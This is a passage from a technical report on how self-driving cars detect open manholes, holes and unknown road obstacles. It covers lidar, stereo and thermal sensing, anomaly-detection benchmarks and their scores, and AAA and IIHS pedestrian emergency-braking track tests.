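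The calculation can also start from the lidar's beam spacing and give the highest speed at which the car can stop in time. If a lidar with beams 0.4 degrees apart is sure to put one beam in the manhole only within 12 metres, that speed is about 21 mph. It falls to about 15 mph if the software waits until three beams are in the opening at once. With beams 0.1 degrees apart, the single-beam limit rises to about 33 mph.

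The National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) at Carnegie Mellon University says that detecting holes and ditches at the ranges a vehicle needs is "nearly impossible for ladar and difficult for cameras" (ladar is another word for lidar). NREC built a prototype for the US Department of Defense that learns from its own sensor data what objects look like from far away.

A car can also avoid the hole without stopping. Larson points out that a vehicle can straddle a ditch narrower than the space between its wheels, and a 0.6-metre manhole fits between the wheels of most cars. Moving less than a metre sideways within the lane might be enough. The car would still have to detect the hole early enough to steer smoothly, and would need to know the hole's position to within perhaps 20 cm.

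### Gaps and range jumps in lidar data

On intact, level road, each lidar beam lands a predictable distance beyond the one below it. A beam that just clears the near edge of an open manhole hits the far wall instead, so it travels up to 60 cm farther than it would on intact road and returns from slightly below road level. To the left and right of the hole, the same beam hits the road at the usual distance, so the hole appears as a small outward dent in an otherwise smooth line of points. If the wall is wet or very dark, the pulse may not return, which leaves a gap in the line.

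Larson's rule-based detector works outwards along each column of laser points. It flags a gap between points if the gap is longer than a flat road would produce with beams spaced one and a half times as far apart as normal. It then checks whether the ground after the gap drops or rises steeply, as the far wall of a ditch would. A gap that passes this check is only a "potential" negative obstacle. The vehicle slows down and waits for better data, which the larger vehicle gets between 4.8 and 5.9 metres from the hole. Larson also trained a classifier on examples of gaps with and without holes.

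He tested both methods in simulation, because it is hard to find or dig enough holes and record exactly where they are. For the larger vehicle, the holes were 1 metre long, 1 metre wide and 2.5 metres deep, and the lidar was 1.81 metres above the ground. In one set of eight terrains, the trained classifier found every hole and the rule-based detector found 89 per cent. In another set of eight, the rule-based detector found only 31 per cent, so its performance depended heavily on the terrain.

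The trained classifier was accurate to about 20 metres on smooth ground and 16 metres on rough ground. Beyond those distances it labelled most gaps as holes, even where there was no hole. Larson suspected that holes at that range were smaller than the spacing between beams. The formula supports this, since a 1-metre hole about 15 metres away fills the same angle as the average gap between his beams. A manhole is smaller, so the limit would be closer. On a real off-road course in California, his system flagged a steep slope from 82.6 metres away, but a slope is far bigger than a manhole, and he had no independent record of the hazards there.

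Several harmless things also produce missing or distant returns:

- **Puddles.** Water reflects most of the laser light away from the sensor. Arvanitis, Stagakis and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Saliency-based Obstacle Detection and AR Rendering for Increased Situational Awareness*, note that it appears in lidar data as a black hole. They also describe a method that looks for large patches of missing data in order to find potholes full of water.
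- **Wet covers.** A film of water on smooth iron can act as a mirror in the same way, so a closed cover after rain may leave a gap where an open shaft would.
- **Dark asphalt and fresh patches.** From 30 metres away, the beam meets the road at less than 4 degrees, and a dark surface may send too little light back for the sensor to register.

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* avoids this difficulty by assuming that every beam that hits the ground within range comes back. If that were always true, a missing return would be good evidence of a hole. But some beams that hit a wet street don't come back, so a missing return there is only weak evidence of a hole.

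The size of the range jump can help distinguish some puddles from open manholes. If the water reflects a tree or a wall back to the sensor, the measured distance may be 10 or 20 metres too long. From 20 or 30 metres away, the far wall of a manhole can add only about 60 cm. But an open manhole filled to the brim with water reflects light just as a puddle does, so a system that has learned to ignore puddles could drive straight into it.

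### The hidden space behind the near edge

Another approach is to map the places that the sensors should have covered but haven't. *Potential Negative Obstacle Detection by Occlusion Labeling* (Heckman, Lalonde and colleagues, 2007) describes software that builds a three-dimensional record of the laser points and sorts them into basic types. It then finds the regions that lie in the laser shadow of something else and labels each shadow according to its surroundings. A shadow behind a tree trunk probably hides ordinary ground, but one that starts at ground level, with nothing standing in front of it, may be a hole. The team tested the method on recorded data from natural terrain and on a moving experimental army vehicle.

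Morton and Olson criticise methods of this kind for needing a lot of computation and for postponing the decision until the robot is closer. Their classifier uses the difference in height across a gap, the length of the gap and the density of laser points around it. A gap among closely spaced points is good evidence of a hole, but a gap among sparse points may only be the normal space between beams. In a test on a small robot, the classifier detected a 12 cm drop at a kerb from the required distance of half a metre, while a simpler rule based on slope would have detected it only from 18 cm. By the same reasoning, a 60 cm gap at 30 metres is very weak evidence of a hole if the lidar's beams land 4 metres apart.

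Autonomous Solutions, Inc. (ASI), which automates industrial vehicles, announced a commercial occlusion-mapping system in 2019. *ASI Improves Autonomous Vehicle Obstacle Detection Algorithm* (Rees, 2019) explains that the system combines a model of what the sensors should detect with a running estimate of which areas they have missed, and passes the result to the navigation software. *ASI improves algorithm to detect drop-offs and large negative obstacles* (Heeps, 2019) lists canals, ditches, stairs and dump edges at mines as hazards the system can be used to detect. Neither article gives a detection distance, and most of these hazards are much larger than a manhole.

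City streets leave many gaps in lidar data because parked cars and hill crests hide the road beyond them from the laser. *STEP* (2023) reports that similar gaps caused errors in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore tunnels and caves. When a robot turned out of a narrow passage into a new room, the lidar took a moment to cover the floor, and the software treated the missing data as holes. The developers added a check that accepts a gap as a hole only after the robot has scanned the area for long enough and from different positions.

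A slow robot has time for this, but a car at 30 mph covers the distance from 40 to 22 metres in about 1.3 seconds. In that time, a lidar running at ten frames a second captures about 13 frames, all from nearly the same direction. In principle, other vehicles could supply the missing viewpoints. Arvanitis and colleagues built a simulation in which cars share the positions of potholes, so that every car after the first to arrive gets a warning before the hole is in view.

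### Depth from two cameras

A stereo pair of cameras measures distance from how far a point shifts between the left and right images. With 31 cm between the cameras, as on one of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's vehicles, and the illustrative 0.02-degree pixels, a point 30 metres away shifts by about 30 pixels. The far wall of the manhole is 60 cm farther away and shifts by about 0.6 pixels less. This is the largest possible difference between an open shaft and a flat cover at 30 metres, and it grows to about 2.3 pixels at 15 metres.

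Stereo software also compares small blocks of pixels, because single pixels are too easy to mismatch. According to Rankin and colleagues, a hole typically has to cover at least seven rows of pixels before stereo depth alone reveals it. That happens at about 21 metres for the illustrative colour camera, slightly less than the stopping distance from 30 mph, and at about 12 metres for the thermal camera with 0.064-degree rows.

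Stereo depth data can also suggest a hole where there is none. Stereo matching needs visible texture, and smooth asphalt may have little. Rankin and colleagues show a thermal image in which hot blacktop on a sunny day was so bright that the software lost depth data over much of the road, although the surface was intact. Reflections are worse, because they produce depth data that look valid. In one of their runs along a dirt track, the part of a puddle that reflected trees measured about as far away as the trees themselves. Their water detector uses this effect by looking for ground that appears as far away as something above the horizon. It first detected the puddle from 12 metres away.

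### Heat at night

Holes tend to stay warmer than the ground around them after dark. Open ground loses heat to the cold night sky, but the walls of a hole lose less because they partly face each other and are somewhat sheltered from the wind. A thermal camera can therefore show a hole as a bright patch even when very little of its inside is visible.

To test this, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory team photographed a trench 0.53 metres wide in soil every hour for 24 hours, from four directions and six distances. In every direction, the inside of the trench was warmer than the surrounding ground from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Rankin, Huertas and Matthies (2007) then combined thermal images with stereo depth data. Their software searches the thermal image for closed outlines and uses the depth data to exclude warm objects that stand above the ground.

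In one approach to the trench from 16.8 metres, the combined method detected it in all 20 frames with no false alarms. At the farthest point the trench filled only three rows of the image, whereas stereo alone would typically need seven. This is probably the most encouraging result in the off-road work, because the trench was slightly narrower than a manhole. But it comes from a single sequence with one trench in open soil, and 16.8 metres is short of the 22 metres a car needs at 30 mph. The thermal cameras available by 2011 had rows a quarter of the size, and Rankin and colleagues expected them to extend the range.

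Rankin and Matthies suggest in *Using Thermal Radiation in Detection of Negative Obstacles* that the idea could also help human drivers, since some passenger cars already have infrared cameras for night driving.

Other things on a city street are also warm at night. In a separate 24-hour recording, Rankin and colleagues found that a large body of water was warmer than the soil and plants around it from 11 p.m. to 4 a.m., so a deep pool could resemble a hole. A closed iron cover over a warm sewer might also stand out from the asphalt. By day, the temperature difference between a hole and the road depends on the sun and can reverse. A hole cooler than the road appears as a dark patch, but shadows, vegetation and water can also appear dark.

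### Why a cover and an open shaft look alike

In an ordinary photograph, a closed cover often looks like a dark disc because it is made of old iron, and an open shaft looks like one because little light comes back out of it. Close up, the cover's raised pattern distinguishes it from an open shaft. At 30 metres, the whole disc is three or four pixel rows high in the illustrative camera, too few to show much of a pattern. The visible 4 cm of the shaft's far wall takes up those same rows and could be mistaken for the iron frame around a closed cover.

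Lighting can make this worse. A wet cover may reflect the sky and look pale, or reflect a dark building and look black. Arvanitis and colleagues note that one pothole detector based on image texture can't easily distinguish a hole from a shadow. A fresh round patch of asphalt would probably cause a similar problem. Arvanitis and colleagues also note that most researchers test pothole detectors on their own data, so the results are hard to compare.

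A single camera can estimate some depth from the car's motion, but its view of a hole straight ahead changes very little until the car is close. Researchers have also trained image detectors on photographs of manholes with and without covers, and a later section describes how well these detectors work.

A prior map may be out of date about the covers, but it could at least give the system the positions of the manholes so that it can examine those places more carefully. Farm vehicles have the same problem. They often drive the same terrain day after day or year after year, but still have to detect places where water has washed the ground away (Moorehead, 2021, *Unsettled Topics in Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Agricultural Vehicles*).

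## Benchmark tests of detecting unknown objects on the road

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often a network gives unfamiliar objects a high anomaly score. A benchmark is a public collection of images or lidar scans with a fixed scoring rule. Researchers train the network on ordinary street scenes, then test it on scenes containing kinds of objects that were absent from its training data.

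Camera-based networks are usually trained on ordinary scenes from Cityscapes, a dataset of German streets with 2,975 training images and 19 categories, including road, car, person and vegetation. The network gives every pixel of a test image an anomaly score. People have labelled each pixel by hand as "anomaly", "not anomaly" or "void". The benchmark ignores void pixels and measures how well the scores separate anomaly pixels from non-anomaly pixels.

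### Average precision and the false-positive rate

Average precision (AP) measures how close the anomalous pixels come to the top when the software ranks all pixels by anomaly score. Suppose a tiny image has ten pixels, three of them on an unknown object, and these three rank first, third and sixth. At each of those ranks, precision is the share of pixels so far that belong to the object: 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6. Average precision is the mean of the three:

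AP = (1 + 0.67 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.72, or 72 per cent

A perfect ranking scores 100 per cent, and a random one scores roughly the share of anomalous pixels in the data. That share is about 14 per cent in one of the datasets below and 0.3 per cent in another, so a score of 40 per cent is modest on the first but impressive on the second.

The false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall (FPR95) is the share of normal pixels a network flags when its threshold is just low enough to catch 95 per cent of the anomalous pixels. With 100 object pixels and 10,000 road pixels, a network that has to flag 500 road pixels to catch 95 object pixels has an FPR95 of 5 per cent. Even at this low rate, only 95 of the 595 flagged pixels, or 16 per cent, are on the object.

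Both measures count pixels, so large objects dominate them. If a nearby sofa covers 9,500 pixels and five distant bricks cover 100 each, a network that marks the whole sofa but none of the bricks still reaches 95 per cent recall. Some benchmarks therefore also score each object separately, whatever its size.

### The main datasets

Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, made what they believe was the first public dataset of small hazards and lost cargo on the road. They used a pair of cameras to film 37 kinds of object, including a pallet and a football, in 13 street settings. They labelled every tenth frame of the 112 video sequences, 2,104 frames in total. Their detector tests whether a road-like surface or an upright one better explains the difference between the two cameras' views of each small patch of the image, without learning categories of object. It could detect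 objects only 5 cm high from 20 metres away, where they fill about six rows of pixels in the camera image.

Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, criticise Lost and Found for labelling children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes contains both. They also find its objects too uniform. They count nine types, presumably because they group similar objects together, and note that many of the images are neighbouring frames of the same video.

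Fishyscapes, from 2019, has two parts. One contains cleaned-up images from Lost and Found, and the other Cityscapes scenes with objects pasted in from a general photo collection. Chan and colleagues consider such composites unrealistic, and methods that train on pasted objects have an advantage on them.

Chan and colleagues made two datasets of real photographs:

- **RoadAnomaly21** has 100 images from the web, each of a different scene, with 26 types of anomaly, such as animals and unusual vehicles. An anomaly is anything that clearly falls outside the 19 Cityscapes categories. It can be anywhere in the picture and fill up to 40 per cent of it.
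- **RoadObstacle21** has 327 images of the road ahead, with 31 types of obstacle, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The obstacles lie at various distances and fill 0.1 per cent of the picture on average. Only the road counts, and the task is to mark any part of it that a car can't drive on, whether or not the network knows the category.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* keeps its test labels private, so developers must submit their predictions to a server and can't tune a method to the answers. RoadObstacle21 includes some images taken in snow or darkness. The dataset covers seven types of road in Germany and Switzerland, according to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023). Chan and colleagues collected another 85 images at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of their experiments because these images differ so much from the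 training data.

Lidar had no comparable benchmark until Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, published one with lidar scans and matching camera images. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes STU as 72 driving sequences recorded with a 128-beam lidar. Some show unexpected objects the car encountered in real traffic, and others show objects the STU team put out, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. Two sequences are for training on known categories, 19 for validation and 51 for the final test.

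### Camera scores from 2017 to 2026

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) compares its own method with earlier ones. The table gives some of its results, as percentages, for the real images in Fishyscapes and for RoadObstacle21.

| Method | Fishyscapes AP | Fishyscapes FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 AP | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
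| Highest softmax probability (2017) | 6.0 | 45.6 | 43.4 | 3.8 |
| PEBAL (2022) | 58.8 | 4.8 | 10.5 | 7.9 |
| RPL+CoroCL (2023) | 70.6 | 2.5 | 96.9 | 0.1 |
| Maskomaly (2023) | 17.2 | 35.7 | 88.5 | 2.8 |
| Road gaps checked with CLIP (2026) | 67.4 | 11.2 | 93.2 | 0.4 |
| The same with extra phrases | 75.0 | 11.2 | 93.2 | 0.4 |

The method in the first row treats a pixel as anomalous if even its most probable category has a low softmax probability. On Fishyscapes, the maximum-logit score gets 18.8 per cent with the same kind of network, about three times the first method's result. This fits the argument that softmax discards useful information about how well a pixel matches any category. But 18.8 per cent is still poor, and most of the later progress came from better networks and training on artificial anomalies.

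A good score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. PEBAL retrains the network on pasted objects and does fairly well on Fishyscapes, but scores only 10.5 per cent on RoadObstacle21. RPL+CoroCL also learns from pasted objects and does well on both. Small differences in the table mean little, because Yan and Elger list only 100 validation images for this part of Fishyscapes and 30 for RoadObstacle21.

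### Looking for gaps in the road

Yan and Elger's method adds a few steps to a network that developers have already trained on Cityscapes:

1. The network produces 100 candidate masks, each covering part of the image. One of them consistently covers the road.
2. The software traces the outline of the road mask and fills it in. Any area inside the outline that the network didn't mark as road is a gap.
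3. The software cuts out each gap as a small picture and passes it to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP compares the picture with a phrase for each of the 19 known categories, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road".
4. If one known category gets a confidence above 80 per cent, the gap receives a low anomaly score. Otherwise it receives 0.99.

Elsewhere in the image, the scores come from Maskomaly, the older method that this one extends. On Fishyscapes, the added steps raised average precision from 17.2 to 67.4 per cent. General phrases such as "something unusual in a driving scene" raised it to 75.0 per cent, the highest in the comparison. The method needs no retraining or examples of unknown objects.

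It does less well when it has to catch nearly all the pixels that belong to unknown objects. On Fishyscapes, its FPR95, the share of normal pixels it wrongly flags when it catches 95 per cent of the unknown ones, is over four times that of RPL+CoroCL. On RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 images, its FPR95 is 29 per cent, against 7 per cent for the best method. Yan and Elger also found by trial which of the 100 masks covers the road, and a different mask could cover it if developers retrain the network.

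Because the method starts from the road surface, it could in principle detect an open manhole, if the network left the dark disc as a gap in its road mask and CLIP did not match the disc to the phrase for road. A closed cover might produce the same gap, and CLIP would then have to distinguish the two from a few rows of pixels. CLIP may well match a leaf pile to vegetation, which would give the pile a low anomaly score. A pile against the kerb might not produce a gap at all, because it would only dent the outline of the road.

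### Training on painted-in objects

A detector that outputs boxes can miss an object and leave it out of its output entirely, whereas a method that scores pixels gives every pixel a score. Ordinary training makes this more likely because it treats anything without a label as background.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, trained a detector to put boxes round unknown objects by showing it artificial ones. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and used a list of 90, including household items and animals. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, painted these into real street photographs, either in place of a known object or on empty road. A second model, Grounding DINO, checked the results and drew a tight box round the intended object if it found it. If the generator had replaced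 a car with another car, the software restored the original, and if there was no recognisable object, it deleted the box. They then trained the detector on 10,702 images containing 15,604 artificial anomalies, all labelled as one extra category.

The test was OoDIS, a benchmark that scores the detection of separate objects in the Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan images. Its main measure is average precision for boxes, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well a box must fit. The best versions of the detector scored 57.6 per cent on RoadObstacle21, 29.4 on RoadAnomaly21 and 39.2 on Fishyscapes, compared with 48.5, 22.7 and 22.7 for the strongest earlier method. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that RoadAnomaly21 is harder partly because its web photographs don't look like the view from a car and some show dense groups, such as a flock of sheep.

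On RoadObstacle21, a detector found 142 of 557 obstacles without the artificial anomalies and 474 (85 per cent) with them, but false detections rose from 144 to 471. On Lost and Found, adding the anomalies increased the number of objects found from 553 to 1,245 out of 1,928. False detections fell from 3,932 to 2,565, which is still about two for every correct detection.

The extra category also made the detector slightly worse at finding familiar road users. Average precision over all known categories fell from 40.8 to 38.8 per cent. For pedestrians it fell from 42.3 to 41.4, and for bicycles from 35.8 to 32.3. Precision fell most for rare categories when the generator had painted over some of their training examples. Using only a quarter of the altered images avoided nearly all of this loss and kept most of the gain.

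These results partly answer the objection that a network trained with a category called "other" learns only the particular objects its developers thought of. Twenty of the 90 listed objects also appear in the test images. When Ilyas and colleagues removed those twenty from training, one detector's score fell by at most 1.5 points. Another detector's score fell by 3.6 points on Lost and Found, but it fell by 4.1 points when they instead removed twenty objects that don't appear in the tests. The detectors had therefore learned something more general than how to recognize the listed objects.

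This is less certain to apply to holes. Developers could use an image generator to paint open manholes, but the checking step would keep only those Grounding DINO recognised. The detector would also have to learn to tell an open manhole from a closed one, which it would probably see far more often.

### Using video to suppress flicker

A network that processes each frame separately may mark an object in one frame and miss it in the next. A tracker that requires several matching frames could then drop a real hazard. Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, try to prevent this with SAM 2, a model that outlines objects in video and combines each new frame with a memory of its earlier outlines. They added a component that produces a mask for each known street category, and trained only this component, on video without obstacles. A pixel that matches no known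 category well gets a high anomaly score.

On Lost and Found, this method had an FPR95 of 6.2 per cent, compared with 22.8 per cent for the best single-frame method. On a new dataset of 12,480 frames from long videos in China, its FPR95 was 3.9 per cent, compared with 21.7 per cent for the next best method. The obstacles in that dataset are traffic cones, poles, tricycles and dustbins. But the method's average precision there was only 2.1 per cent, so a high score was still very weak evidence of an obstacle.

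Rai and colleagues also measure consistency. If an object covers 100 pixels throughout a short clip and the software marks only 60 of them in every frame, its consistency on the object is 60 per cent. They combine this with the same measure for the background, so that a method can't do well by marking everything. On Lost and Found, the video method scored 54 per cent, hardly better than the 52 per cent for the maximum-logit method, which uses single frames. On SOS, another German dataset, the video method scored 43 per cent, below the single-frame method's 60 per cent. Its clearest gain was on the long Chinese videos, where it scored 8.3 per cent and no other method reached 2 per cent.

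The method outlines whole objects poorly. On a measure that combines missed and falsely reported objects, it scored 15 per cent on Lost and Found, while the best single-frame method scored 47. Extending its memory from two frames to eight reduced average precision on SOS from 65 to 17 per cent. Rai and colleagues suspect that this is because the frames were about a third of a second apart. At 50 km/h, a car moves nearly five metres in that time, so the frames have less in common than those in a real driving system.

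All the methods were trained on German roads and had trouble on Indian ones. The video method's average precision fell from 58 per cent on Lost and Found to 14 per cent on an Indian dataset, and its FPR95 rose to 26 per cent. Rai and colleagues observed even more false alarms at night. An anomaly detector therefore has its own operating domain, and it can mistake an unfamiliar street for an unknown object.

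### Lidar results

Scores for lidar are much lower. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) evaluates several methods on the STU validation data, using points between 2.5 and 50 metres away. The 1,960 scans contain about 194 million points, of which only 87,499, or about one in 2,200, belong to an unexpected object.

| Method | Sensors | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Lidar | 6.9% | 37.3% |
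| REL | Lidar | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| LIDO | Lidar | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| ReinSeg | Lidar and eight cameras | 35.7% | 10.6% |

A deep ensemble trains several networks separately and combines their outputs. REL, the method from *Relative Energy Learning*, trains on artificial anomalies. LIDO learns how the network typically represents points of each known category and flags points that don't fit. Zhang and colleagues' table doesn't show which method is best, because it leaves out *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which also uses STU.

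ReinSeg adds camera information to LIDO. It divides the ground into 25 cm squares, looks up relevant features in the camera images for each square that contains lidar points, and adjusts the description of those points before LIDO scores them. The adjustment can't exceed 10 per cent of the original values. Without this limit, average precision fell to 18.4 per cent. The whole system takes 46 milliseconds per scan on a powerful graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels about 64 cm in that time.

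The camera images account for only part of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues first retrained LIDO on STU, which brought average precision to 30.0 per cent. Adding the new layers without any images raised it to 33.0 per cent, and adding the images raised it by another 2.7 points.

Another of their experiments shows why average precision alone can be misleading. When they also let LIDO change during the camera training, average precision rose to 40.0 per cent, better than the final system. But FPR95 rose to 51.8 per cent, which means that catching 95 per cent of the anomalous points required wrongly flagging about half of the normal ones.

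Fishyscapes and STU contain different objects and streets, and anomalies are about six times rarer in STU, which lowers average precision even for an equally good detector. A detector that catches 95 per cent of anomalies and flags 10 per cent of normal points would have a precision of about 2.6 per cent with the Fishyscapes share of anomalies and 0.4 per cent with the STU share. The scores of 75 per cent on Fishyscapes and 36 per cent on STU therefore do not show that cameras are twice as good.

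However, lidar provides less data about unknown objects than cameras do. An average object in the real Fishyscapes images covers about 2,700 pixels, but an average STU scan contains only 45 anomalous points in total. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) add in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* that lidar points are irregularly spaced and vary in density, which makes it harder to distinguish familiar shapes from unfamiliar ones. But each point has a measured position, which a planner needs in order to brake or steer round the object.

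### From pixel errors to false alarms per hour

None of these measures is an hourly rate of unnecessary braking, which is what a passenger would notice. Converting them to one requires assumptions about how the errors cluster.

On RoadObstacle21, the gap method has an FPR95 of 0.41 per cent. The road fills about 39 per cent of an average test image, or 810,000 pixels, so the method would wrongly flag about 3,300 road pixels per image. A simple size filter would remove these pixels if they were scattered specks, leaving no false alarms. But if they formed one patch, it would be larger than the average obstacle in the dataset, and the car would detect a false obstacle in every frame.

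The timing of errors matters as much, because a shadow or a patch of new asphalt stays in view as the car approaches and can cause false detections in many consecutive frames. A camera running at ten frames a second records 36,000 frames an hour. If one frame in a thousand contains a convincing false obstacle, there are 36 such frames an hour. Suppose the tracker accepts an obstacle only after three consecutive detections. If each shadow or patch causes errors in 12 consecutive frames, the car has three false alarms an hour, or about one every 17 kilometres at 50 km/h. If the errors were independent, a false alarm would occur only about once in 28,000 hours.

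Benchmarks also contain far more hazards than ordinary driving. The detector that Ilyas and colleagues trained produced about one false box for every correct one on RoadObstacle21, where every image shows an obstacle on the road. If only one frame in 10,000 contained an obstacle and false boxes stayed equally common, the detector would produce about 10,000 false boxes for every correct one. Developers would have to set a much higher threshold, and the detector would then find fewer than 85 per cent of the obstacles.

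The STU figures show the same difficulty. At 95 per cent recall, ReinSeg flags about 10,500 normal points per scan along with 42 anomalous ones. No car could brake for all of those, so at any usable threshold the model has to miss many more anomalous points.

### Leaf piles, holes and soft objects

The developers' examples of unknown objects include pallets, toys, animals and chairs, but not leaf piles or open manholes. The labelling rules fit both of these badly.

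A leaf pile would probably count as vegetation, a known category, on RoadAnomaly21, so a network would lose points for flagging it. On RoadObstacle21, the same pile in the middle of the lane would probably count as an obstacle, and a network would lose points for ignoring it. The same probably applies to the fallen tree that Huang and colleagues discuss.

The aim of RoadObstacle21 is to find every part of the road that a car can't drive on, which includes an open manhole. But its labelling instructions are about objects surrounded by drivable road, and they count areas that merely look different as drivable. A network should therefore ignore a closed cover, and learning to ignore dark discs won't lower its score unless the images also include open shafts. In Lost and Found, Pinggera and colleagues treat objects lower than 5 cm as harmless and leave them out of their results. A hole has no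 height above the road, so this rule can't identify it as dangerous.

People are a known category in Cityscapes, so these benchmarks don't measure how well a car detects someone standing in the road. Improving one kind of detection can slightly weaken another, as with the small drop in pedestrian detection that Ilyas and colleagues found.

The benchmarks also do not evaluate the decision to drive over something. RoadObstacle21 has one label for all obstacles, so a stuffed toy counts the same as a tree stump. A network can achieve a perfect result by giving both the same high score, and a planner that receives only that score would have to brake equally hard for each.

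## Track tests with people standing or appearing in the road

Testers use dummies on closed tracks to find out whether a car stops for a person. The result depends mostly on how far the car is from the dummy when the system detects it.

### How much road the car needs

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) when a person comes into view. The system takes half a second to detect the person and apply the brakes, and the car then slows at 7 metres per second squared. It covers 11.2 × 0.5 = 5.6 metres before braking starts and 11.2² / (2 × 7) ≈ 9.0 metres while braking, so it needs about 14.6 metres to stop.

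If the person appears only 10 metres ahead, 4.4 metres remain for braking. The speed at impact is

v_impact = √(v² − 2a(D − vt))

where v is the initial speed, a the deceleration, D the distance at which the person appears and t the delay. Here that gives √(125.4 − 61.6) ≈ 8.0 metres per second, or 18 mph, and the car still has about half its original energy. If the system waits another half second for a firm label, the car travels 11.2 metres before it brakes and hits the person at the full 25 mph.

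| Person appears at | Impact speed, 0.5 s delay | Impact speed, 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | stops in time | 3 mph |
| 15 m | stops in time | 19 mph |
| 12 m | 13 mph | 24 mph |
| 10 m | 18 mph | 25 mph |
| 8 m | 21 mph | 25 mph |

Slowing down beforehand helps as much as reacting faster. With the half-second delay, a car doing just under 20 mph can stop within 10 metres. A driverless car can slow to that speed when it passes a row of parked vans. Track tests fix the speed in advance, so they don't measure whether a car would slow down as a precaution.

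### AAA's tests by day and night

Most published track results are for automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function in ordinary cars that brakes if the driver doesn't react to an imminent collision. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American motoring organisation AAA tested four cars. Each approached at 25 mph on dry asphalt while an adult dummy with moving limbs crossed its path at walking pace. At night the cars used low beams, and there were no street lights. The test driver kept a steady foot on the accelerator until the collision warning sounded, released it within half a second and never touched the brake.

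The table shows how many of five runs each car completed without hitting the dummy.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

When the dummy wore ordinary clothing at night, the cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs. In the same test in 2019, older versions of the four models hit it in all 16 runs without giving a warning.

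By day, the Accord began to brake about 11.4 metres from the dummy and stopped about 2.7 metres short of it. This implies an average deceleration of about 7 metres per second squared, which matches the assumed figure, although the peaks were higher.

At night the Accord either braked later, between 5.9 and 9.9 metres from the dummy, or didn't brake at all. The Malibu braked inconsistently even after it had detected the dummy. In two runs it began to brake about 8.8 metres away. It stopped more than a metre short in one, but in the other it braked less hard and hit the dummy at 35 km/h. The system's confidence in the detection may have dropped partway through, but the test can't confirm this because it recorded only the car's behaviour.

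In daylight, the Tesla didn't apply emergency braking in any of the five runs with ordinary clothing. It avoided a collision in three of them, which AAA attributes to regenerative braking, the slowing of an electric car when the driver releases the accelerator. This braking peaked at 0.2 g. At that rate a car needs about 32 metres to stop from 25 mph, but the warnings came no more than 27 metres from the dummy, so the Tesla can't have stopped in time. It must have slowed just enough for the dummy to walk clear, by between 14 and 22 centimetres. It would have hit a person who was standing still, and probably also a walking one if the driver had ignored the warning.

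### People who stand still

The moving dummy may be an easier target than a person standing in the lane. Suppose a pedestrian 25 metres ahead is walking across the road at 5 km/h. In a tenth of a second, they move about 14 centimetres sideways, or roughly 16 pixels in the illustrative camera with 0.02-degree pixels. The image of a person standing straight ahead doesn't shift sideways. It only grows, at the same rate as the image of a signpost at that distance, so a detector that relies on movement can't tell the person from the background. Radar has the equivalent problem with speed, as described earlier.

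AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) includes a test with two adult dummies standing at the side of the road. At 20 mph by day, the cars hit one of the standing pair in 80 per cent of runs, compared with 60 per cent for an adult dummy crossing the road. Standing still may not explain the difference, because the standing dummies were also in a different position. The systems tested are now seven years old.

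The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has a test that comes closer to a person standing in the road. In the version that IIHS (2022) describes in a petition, the car approaches an adult dummy at 25 and 37 mph. The dummy stands in the lane, facing away from traffic, although the test is meant to represent someone walking along the edge of the lane in the same direction as the car.

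IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) gives the first night ratings for 23 vehicles. The ratings combine the lane-edge scenario with one in which an adult crosses the road as the vehicle approaches at 12 or 25 mph. Ambient light had to stay below 1 lux, about the level of a full moon. Four vehicles earned the top rating, seven the next, eight a basic rating and four no credit, although 19 of the 23 had one of the top two ratings by day. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in both scenarios at every speed with both low and high beams. The other three top-rated vehicles avoided it at 25 mph in the lane-edge scenario but hit it at 37 mph after slowing substantially.

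Speed explains much of that difference. With the same delay and deceleration as before, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 37 mph, nearly twice as far as from 25 mph. At 25 mph, the best systems avoided both the crossing dummy and the lane-edge dummy, so automatic braking can work for people who are standing still.

Three Volkswagens in the ratings used radar alone, and IIHS calculated their night scores from their daylight performance, presumably because radar doesn't need light. All three got only a basic rating, so their daylight performance was mediocre. This suggests that a radar that works in the dark isn't enough to protect pedestrians.

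The scoring also gives credit for driver warnings, which are no use in a car with nobody at the wheel. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, a vehicle earns points in the 37 mph lane-edge test if it warns the driver at least 2.1 seconds before impact, when it is about 35 metres away and an alert driver still has room to stop.

### Clothing that helps people and confuses cars

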